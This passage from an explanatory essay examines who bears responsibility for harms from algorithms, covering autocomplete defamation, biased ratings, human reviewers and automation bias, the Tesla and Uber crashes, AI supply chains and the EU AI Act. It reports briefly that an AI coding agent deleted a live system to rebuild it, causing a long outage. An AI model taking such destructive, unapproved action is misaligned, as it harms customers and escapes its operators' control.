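The objection is more serious in politics. If Google discounted flags from one party's supporters because it found they flagged more readily, it would be weighting people's reactions by their politics. A few companies would then decide how much each side's reactions should count, and users would have no say.

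One reply is that the operator's judgement is already in the system. Giving every flag equal weight means treating a complaint from someone who flags everything and one from someone who rarely complains as equally good evidence. Leaving the flags alone is therefore not neutral, but this does not justify any particular correction.

A better reply depends on the difference between a rule for one person's mail and a signal pooled across users. The customers who flagged the garden centre can still send its mail to their own spam folders. The operator would limit only how their flags affect other people's mail, and those customers never claimed to know what other people wanted.

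Sometimes a correction also brings the result closer to what people meant to say. Uber asks passengers to rate a trip, so removing the influence of the driver's race leaves their opinion of the trip intact. The clearer question in the ratings experiments had a similar effect, and customers still made the judgement themselves.

These replies are less convincing when users have nothing to be mistaken about. Someone who finds a party's emails irritating is not making an error that Google can correct. Google would do better to apply that preference in the person's own account than to decide how much irritation is legitimate.

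### Search suggestions in Germany

German judges considered the view that an algorithm merely mirrors its users in a case about Google's search suggestions. In May 2010 a businessman identified as R.S. found that Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" (fraud) when he typed his name. He and his company sued. Google's software chose suggestions partly by counting other people's searches. The appeal court in Cologne ruled that the suggestions meant only that earlier users had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared in linked pages. Because this was true, the court held, R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions.

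Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned that ruling in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The judges reasoned that people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, and that Google designs the feature to be useful in this way. Readers would therefore take the suggestion to mean that R.S. had something to do with fraud. The court treated the suggestion as Google's own content because Google's program had analysed users' behaviour and made the connection.

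But the judges considered developing the software a legitimate business activity, and they noted that defamatory combinations arise only when users search in a certain way. Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run, so Google's duty to check generally began when it learned of a violation. It then had to prevent similar violations in future.

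The BGH was deciding who must correct a harmful result and when that duty begins. It assumed for the appeal that R.S. had no link to fraud or Scientology, and sent the case back to the Cologne court to consider whether Google had breached its duty. The BGH rejected the mirror view of what the suggestions meant, but took users' role into account when deciding what Google had to do.

A duty that begins when someone complains works for a person who can find the problem by typing his own name. It would be less useful to the clinic, which might never learn that its reminders had gone to spam.

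### Customers' preferences in US employment law

American employers generally cannot excuse discrimination by saying that their customers wanted it. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline had refused to hire a man as a cabin attendant because passengers preferred women. A federal appeals court ruled that this preference did not justify the refusal, because the airline's essential business was transporting passengers safely and men could do the job.

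In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), an Indiana nursing home had told a Black nursing assistant not to care for a resident who wanted only white staff. The home argued that it had to respect residents' choices. A federal appeals court said that a resident might be free to hire a white aide at her own expense, but that the home could not assign its own staff by race. The court's distinction resembles the one between a personal rule and a pooled signal, because the employer became responsible for the resident's wish once it imposed that wish on its workers.

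In both cases the judges decided whether the employer was legally liable. The preference plainly came from customers, and it did not matter whether the managers shared it. This reasoning is close to the ownership view.

These rulings are harder to apply to star ratings. Pan American and the nursing home knew which preference they were following and openly treated people differently because of sex or race. A platform that dismisses someone for a low average rating may not know that race affected the ratings. Many platforms also treat their workers as independent contractors, whom the federal employment discrimination law in these cases does not cover.

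### Recommendation feeds in US courts

Recent American cases about recommendation feeds have mostly concerned a different question, whether a feed counts as the company's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that Facebook and YouTube make expressive choices when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds, and that the First Amendment protects those choices. In a footnote, the majority said it did not address feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour, "giving them the content they appear to want". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the constitutional analysis might differ for such feeds.

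In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit applied this reasoning to Section 230, which gives online services immunity only for other people's content. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok had recommended to her. The video encouraged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. The judges ruled that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect the company from her mother's claims about it.

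The judges stressed that TikTok's algorithm also used factors such as age and demographics, and that it recommended the video without any specific request from Nylah. If she had found the video by searching, they wrote, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's content. They ruled only on immunity, not on whether TikTok was at fault, and at that stage they had to accept the mother's allegations as true.

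Goldman (2024), in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objects that holding the wrong party liable does not serve justice, and notes that the challenge is older than TikTok and the internet. The challenge's age is relevant to where the danger originated, but a company can still be responsible for recommending an old danger to a child. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, accepts the result but criticises the reasoning. Judge Paul Matey, who partly dissented, would have relied on TikTok's knowledge instead, protecting the company for hosting the videos but not for knowingly distributing and recommending videos that it knew could be harmful. His approach is closer to the shared view because it depends on what the company knew and did.

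In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Ninth Circuit judges considered a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children unless a parent consents. They wrote that an algorithm responding solely to users' behaviour "probably is not expressive", which goes further than the Supreme Court's footnote. Other algorithms might express a platform's own message, so the judges wanted evidence about each one and declined to block the restriction on feeds.

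EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, had argued in that case that feeds designed to maximise engagement follow users' behaviour and are not the platform's expression. This argument uses the mirror view to defend regulation. If a feed only follows its users, the company has a weaker claim that the First Amendment protects it from regulation. If the feed applies the company's own standards, that claim is stronger, but under the Third Circuit's reasoning the company may lose immunity for its recommendations. The Third Circuit acknowledged that its ruling might depart from those of other appeals courts, so a company might keep its immunity elsewhere.

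None of these judges had to decide whether a feed treated any group unfairly, and the RNC's lawsuit did not settle that question for Gmail's spam filter.

### Two Dutch decisions on biased algorithms

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose decisions are not legally binding, has considered bias more directly. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses its 2023 decision about Breeze, a dating app that suspected its algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. The Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. The case is difficult for anyone who worries about overruling users, since few choices are more personal than whom to date, but users can still decline a date if the algorithm is changed.

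In February 2025 the Institute ruled on job advertisements on Facebook. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the Institute had to consider whether Meta, Facebook's owner, indirectly discriminated in how it showed them to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a disadvantage through an apparently neutral practice without sufficient justification. It does not require an intention to discriminate, so the Institute could find a violation without deciding whether anyone at Meta was prejudiced.

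The Institute found indirect sex discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reports that the algorithm mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, and that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. This duty is more demanding than Google's in the autocomplete case, because Meta could not wait for a complaint before acting. It also suits the harm better, since a woman cannot easily know which job advertisements Facebook did not show her.

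## The people assigned to check the machine

Many organisations monitor software by giving a person the final say on each decision it proposes. This can make it harder to tell who is responsible, even though each decision then has a named person who appears to be responsible for it.

Suppose the mail company responds to the clinic's complaint by hiring reviewers, who see each message the filter selects to divert and press "confirm" or "release". Each reviewer handles 1,200 messages in an eight-hour shift, or one every 24 seconds. The filter is correct on 98 per cent of them. The screen shows the message and its spam score, but not how the filter calculated the score or whether the recipient has dealt with the sender before.

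A reviewer who confirms everything will be right 98 per cent of the time and meet the quota, while one who looks up doubtful senders will fall behind. After a few weeks, most reviewers will probably confirm nearly everything. Each reviewer still sees about 24 wanted messages a day, and one of them is the clinic's reminder. When the patient complains, the company's log shows that a named employee approved the decision.

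The employee assigned as reviewer failed to catch the error. But the company chose the filter, the quota and what the screen shows, and it can now blame the reviewer for the loss.

### Automation bias

The reviewers' habit is an example of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the evidence less carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it, like a reviewer who confirms a reminder that plainly names the recipient and the appointment. Experts make these errors too, and training reduces but does not eliminate them. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged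 them correct three times as often as they were.

An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Staff may also lose the skill they need, because the software now does the work that kept them in practice.

But people do not always defer. American judges often override risk scores that favour releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers can err by disagreeing as well as by agreeing, so a high rate of disagreement does not prove they are doing the job well. Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really checking. If the mail company required each reviewer to release 5 per cent of messages,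 it would get 60 releases a day, at least 36 of them spam.

In some experiments, explaining the software's reasoning made people trust its wrong recommendations more. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer has worked better as a remedy. At the mail company, reviewers would then get through far fewer messages per shift, which would remove much of the reason for having a filter.

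### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the reviewer's position after a failure to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about a troublesome filter and kept the reactor running. Newspapers nonetheless blamed human error in their early headlines. Even the presidential commission,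 which found systemic problems, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot could not work without them and disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

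Elish points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The mail company's procedure has the same effect. If the filter only proposes and a person decides, every misfiled message counts by definition as a human error.

The operators were partly to blame, since those at Three Mile Island did turn off the pumps. Elish objects that they received more of the blame than their control over the events justified. Operators are not blamed this way after every accident. By the time the press reported the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians' only sign of trouble had been their patients' pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly soon after a well-publicised accident,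 especially if the machine behaved as designed and the operator seemed able to intervene. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are.

According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon assigned its AI coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a cost-reporting service in December 2025. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That may be a fair criticism of the engineer, but Amazon required a second person's approval for changes made by human engineers and had not extended this rule to the agent.

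Medsker and Virmani argue that a reviewer needs to know why the software proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse it, needs enough time to think, and needs a power to refuse that the software cannot bypass. The mail company's reviewers have only that power to refuse.

### Whether the law should require human oversight

Governments often require people to check algorithmic decisions. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, most of them proposed or enacted laws, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid this restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Other policies leave the final decision to a person's discretion. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of the policies defines it.

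Green objects first that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, and second that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence and raises the concerns the court wanted to avoid if it does. This slightly overstates the problem, since a score could tip a close case without deciding the others. But the court did rely on judges' discretion to make up for a tool whose accuracy it doubted.

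Oversight also lets an organisation praise its software and then play down the software's role when critics object. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators, because they had put into use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

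Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that any proposed human check works, and get public approval before they start using it. If staff must constantly correct a tool, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The first argument for requiring human oversight is that people can learn facts the software never receives. A caseworker may know that a family has just moved in with relatives, and a judge can hear a defendant explain a missed court date. A person who must sign a decision can also refuse to sign it, and a court or auditor can question that person afterwards.

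Some evidence also suggests that the check can work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, when a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong. Green acknowledges this result but thinks most of the evidence points the other way.

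His first objection therefore depends on the staff and what they can see, and better design could weaken it. The second is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how good the reviewers are. Even if officers caught every false match, a city could still have good reasons not to scan its residents' faces.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, welfare and policing but not ordinary spam filters. Article 14 of its AI Act (2024) requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

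- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. A related article requires deployers to give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

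Article 14 is more demanding than most of the policies that Green criticised. The mail company's arrangement would probably fail it if spam filtering were high-risk, because a reviewer with 24 seconds and an unexplained score can hardly interpret the output. But Article 14 does not say how many errors overseers should catch or how anyone should measure this. Its requirement that people be able to remain aware of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since the bias persists after training. Even if a supplier provided every function on the list, the deployer's staff could still approve almost everything.

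### Experiments on blame and delegation

If a reviewer and a machine both fail, people may not blame them equally. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver able to override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

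When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But when the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants reduced the machine's share of the blame if the other driver was human. The researchers warn that juries could therefore be too lenient towards makers of faulty automated cars. However, participants judged short descriptions, without the lawyers, experts and company documents that a jury sees.

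Other experiments suggest that reviewers have reason to defer to the machine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the researchers varied what participants read about an AI system that had examined the same scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient in the brain bleed case.

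| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---:|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses things | 34.0% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often it raises false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of jurors who sided with the patient by almost 17 points compared with using no AI. In the cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour, compared with 63.5 per cent when the AI had also missed it.

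A radiologist who knew these figures might order a further test whenever the AI raised an alarm, even when confident it was wrong. Such deference would be deliberate self-protection, whereas automation bias is usually described as a lapse of attention. Telling jurors about false alarms removed most of the effect in the brain bleed case, which gives hospitals and suppliers a reason to publish error rates. The study did not test cases in which a radiologist follows the AI and harms a patient with unnecessary treatment.

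The person who sets the machine's task can also feel detached from what it does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. Between 12 and 16 per cent were honest when they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

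Someone who chooses "profit" never has to write an instruction to lie. A manager at the mail company could similarly ask for "more messages per hour" without telling reviewers to stop reading. The studies involved small sums and no victim, so they are weak evidence of how often managers do this, but they suggest that the wording of an instruction can affect how willing people are to cause its consequences.

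### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, an American jury had to divide fault for a fatal crash between a distracted driver and Tesla. The company's Autopilot system can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo.

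McGee was clearly at fault. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he had pressed the accelerator to exceed the 45 mph limit and was on a type of road where Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot.

The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had made such misuse easy. Its software allowed drivers to switch on Autopilot on roads the system could not handle. It measured their attention by the pressure of their hands on the wheel, which some owners imitated with an orange or a water bottle. A driver who ignored the warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the day of the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

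Tesla had also sent drivers mixed messages. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility". A year later, Tesla said in a video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was:

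0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the division as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

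It mattered a great deal who the victims were. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver whom a jury found 67 per cent responsible would recover nothing, however good the evidence against the manufacturer. The same division of fault can therefore cost a company $243 million or nothing, depending on whether the victim was the driver.

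Tesla has appealed. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They say the missing technologies, such as a camera that monitors the driver and software that limits Autopilot to suitable roads, were not standard then. They add that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop for no reason and caused other collisions. They fear that companies will leave out new safety features if offering one exposes them to claims that they should have offered more.

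The argument about braking is reasonable, because that feature carries a real safety risk. It is less persuasive about the other two. In 2017, General Motors had introduced a system that used a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, so Tesla could have known that both were feasible. A longer lockout after a strikeout would have needed no new technology.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. The appeal was before the Eleventh Circuit in July, when Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the states want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

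Electrek also reports that Tesla denied to the plaintiffs that certain data from the crash existed, but an independent researcher managed to recover them. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. Without those data, a jury would have had much less evidence about the machine than about the driver. Juries may get few more chances to weigh such evidence. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that Tesla settled a case about a fatal 2023 crash before jurors could consider Musk's marketing claims.

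### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The employee at the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was distracted, and video showed her looking down just before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

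Elish describes a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), published two months after the crash, which found that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also set up the car, a modified Volvo, to disable Volvo's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Experts expected that the Volvo system would otherwise have stopped the car in time.

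In its final report in 2019, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about the complacency that automation produces. This account is fuller than either "driver error" or "software error" because it includes Uber's responsibility to expect her inattention and guard against it.

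Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Another prosecutor's office charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

She could have braked, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But she had no say over the disabled braking system or Uber's decision to rely on one person to stay alert through long stretches when nothing happened. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury assigned the company a percentage of the responsibility, as the Florida jury did for Tesla.

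## Systems assembled from many suppliers

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a Volvo running Uber's software, so two companies had built systems that might have stopped it. Many software products have more than two suppliers. A business may buy a program from a vendor that rents a model from another company, which rents its servers and buys its training data.

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for several organisations that produce a result together and are linked by the data that passes between them. They argue that most work on the problem of many hands is about how one organisation should account for its own system. In a supply chain, typically no organisation controls the whole.

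### One email and five companies

Suppose the patient had given the clinic a work email address. The employer bought its mail filter from a software vendor. The vendor's program uses a language model to rate how suspicious each incoming message looks, from 0 to 1, and quarantines anything rated above 0.8. The model's maker runs it on a cloud host's servers and trained it partly on emails that a data supplier's workers had labelled safe or suspicious. The supplier had told them to label a message suspicious if it asked the reader to confirm personal details through a link.

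The clinic sends the patient a reminder with a link to confirm a date of birth. The model gives the message a score of 0.83, the program quarantines it, and nobody at the employer checks the quarantine.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What its contract disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The labelling instructions and the choice of workers | The emails and their labels | Any use that others make of the labels |
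| Model maker | The training, the model and its updates | Its own test results and the text that customers send | Harm from customers' use of the model's answers |
| Cloud host | The servers | How much computing the model uses | Losses from outages, and anything that customers run |
| Software vendor | The wording of the request to the model, and the 0.8 threshold | The model's scores, but not its training data | Lost or misfiled mail |
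| Employer | Whether to use the filter, and who checks the quarantine | Which messages the filter held back, but not why | Nothing towards the clinic, with which it has no contract; its staff policy tells employees to look for missing mail themselves |

These contracts are invented, but they follow a pattern that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Companies that offer AI as an online service typically set standard terms that customers must take or leave, disclaim legal accountability for what happens when people use the service, and reserve the right to change or withdraw it. In the 1990s, a software company that disclaimed liability at least left the customer with a copy that stayed the same. Today the model stays on its maker's servers, so the maker keeps control of it after the sale while disclaiming the consequences.

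The five parties are not equally responsible. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some companies in a chain provide only supporting services that hardly affect the outcome. The cloud host is probably one of them, since the same thing would have happened to the reminder on any other company's servers.

### How far each party can see

A company usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the "accountability horizon". The employer knows the vendor and may know which model the vendor uses, but it has never heard of the data supplier. Universities were in a similar position when they bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

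*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that uses a system may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. A supplier may know of the risk but keep the information confidential, as the data supplier might with its labelling instructions. The supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may appear only when several suppliers' products interact.

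An update to the model could create a risk of this last kind. When the vendor set its threshold at 0.8, 50 of every 10,000 wanted messages scored above it. The model maker then releases a version that better distinguishes fraudulent mail from genuine mail but gives both kinds higher scores, so 200 of every 10,000 wanted messages now exceed the threshold. The model maker's tests show an improvement, and the vendor's tests were accurate when it ran them, but the employer loses four times as much wanted mail as before.

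Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk assessment is arguably the wrong tool for these chains, because often no party knows enough about both how the model was made and how people use it. This seems too strong. Without knowing anything about the training data, the vendor could run a sample of real mail through the whole product after every update and count the mistakes. That would reveal the problem, though the vendor might not be able to find the cause or make the model's maker fix it.

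The patient would find it even harder to trace the error. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies keep few records across the chain and each can plausibly blame another. A company can also pay for a problem that began elsewhere. For example, US regulators fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting calls in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Joe Biden. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have little information about who supplies whom in practice.

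### Engineers who leave ethics to someone else

Contracts and secrecy are only part of the explanation. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that systems like theirs could do harm, but thought someone elsewhere in the chain should prevent it.

A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models saw nothing to worry about in his project, reasoning that people can misuse any machine learning. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes equipment for making pipe. If a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, he did not see how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

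An engineer in the middle of the chain had combined existing components into a machine translation demonstration. He did not take full responsibility for the components because other people had built them. He also did not think dealing with biased translations was his job, because the next engineer would know about bias and "the final responsibility lies at the client's side".

People who build finished products do not always accept the responsibility that others pass down to them. A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality software for military clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He did have more control than the others, because his company chose its customers carefully.

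Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat ethics as one more part that somebody else will supply. Some teams gave the ethics work to people with little authority. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a document that describes a model's intended uses and limits.

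The translation engineer did not seem to be making excuses. He apologised at the start because he thought his project was too simple to be useful for research on ethics. People like him may be right that they cannot control how others use their work, but they can often influence it. One participant's team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software for identifying people. Anyone determined could still train a model, but it would take more effort. Another participant watched videos of garment workers' 15-hour days, and her team then kept postponing a project to track the workers' movements until the client lost interest.

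Widder and Nafus recruited participants partly through their own contacts, and all but one identified as men, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. They also conducted the interviews before the release of ChatGPT, and many more companies have since built products on other companies' models.

The researchers suggest three ways forward. If companies keep the modular approach, they could pass a model card along with the model, and each could add what it has learned. Alternatively, customers could routinely question their suppliers and write the answers into contracts. The most radical option is to stop building general-purpose parts and develop software with the people it will affect. One team in North Carolina met weekly with community health workers for 19 months while it developed a patient intake form.

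For the employer's mail filter, the contract would probably help most, because it could require the vendor to test every new version of the model. But the vendor would need a similar promise from the model's maker. The maker has many customers and little reason to negotiate with a small one, so some of the pressure has to come from law.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency what data it held about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

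EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. On SCHUFA's account, OQ could not have obtained that information from anyone, because the lender made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, had made no decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. An agency in SCHUFA's position may therefore produce such scores only under one of the law's exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit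 consent. Michalsons, a South African law firm, explains that the case then went back to the German court to decide whether an exemption in German law applied.

After this ruling, a company whose score effectively determines the decision cannot escape these duties by saying that its customers decide. A company whose score only influences the decision has more room to make that argument. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The judges set no percentage for how often lenders must follow a score, so a lender that approves a third of low-scoring applicants after reading their files might be outside the rule. Adding a reviewer who confirms nearly every refusal should not be enough to avoid the rule, because the CJEU looked at what banks did in practice.

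The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection authority observed that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions that others make. A vendor that ranks job applicants for employers might therefore be making decisions about the applicants. The maker of the mail filter's model probably would not be, since losing one email rarely affects a person as seriously as being refused a loan.

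### Suppliers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems between the supplier, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The supplier must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and make human oversight possible (Article 14). The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

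This division would be easy to evade if each company could choose its own label, so Article 25 says when a deployer or another company becomes the provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

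Suppose an employer finds that its mail software is good at sorting messages and starts using it to rank job applications. Unlike spam filtering, that is generally a high-risk use. The employer replaces the vendor as the provider for that use and takes on the duties of a company that built a hiring system, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that it only used what it bought.

But the employer did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data. Cobbe and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier draft of the Act, which they thought would assign duties to companies that could not fulfil them and protect the companies that could. The final version partly answers the objection by requiring the original provider to give the new one the necessary information and technical access. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider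 on the help they will give, although many free and open-source tools are exempt.

A vendor can avoid handing over its documentation by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable if the vendor wants to prevent such uses, but it would also suit a vendor that expected customers to ignore the warning. The employer would then have all of a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, and the applicants would have little protection unless a regulator stopped the employer from using the system.

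Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

### Two European liability directives

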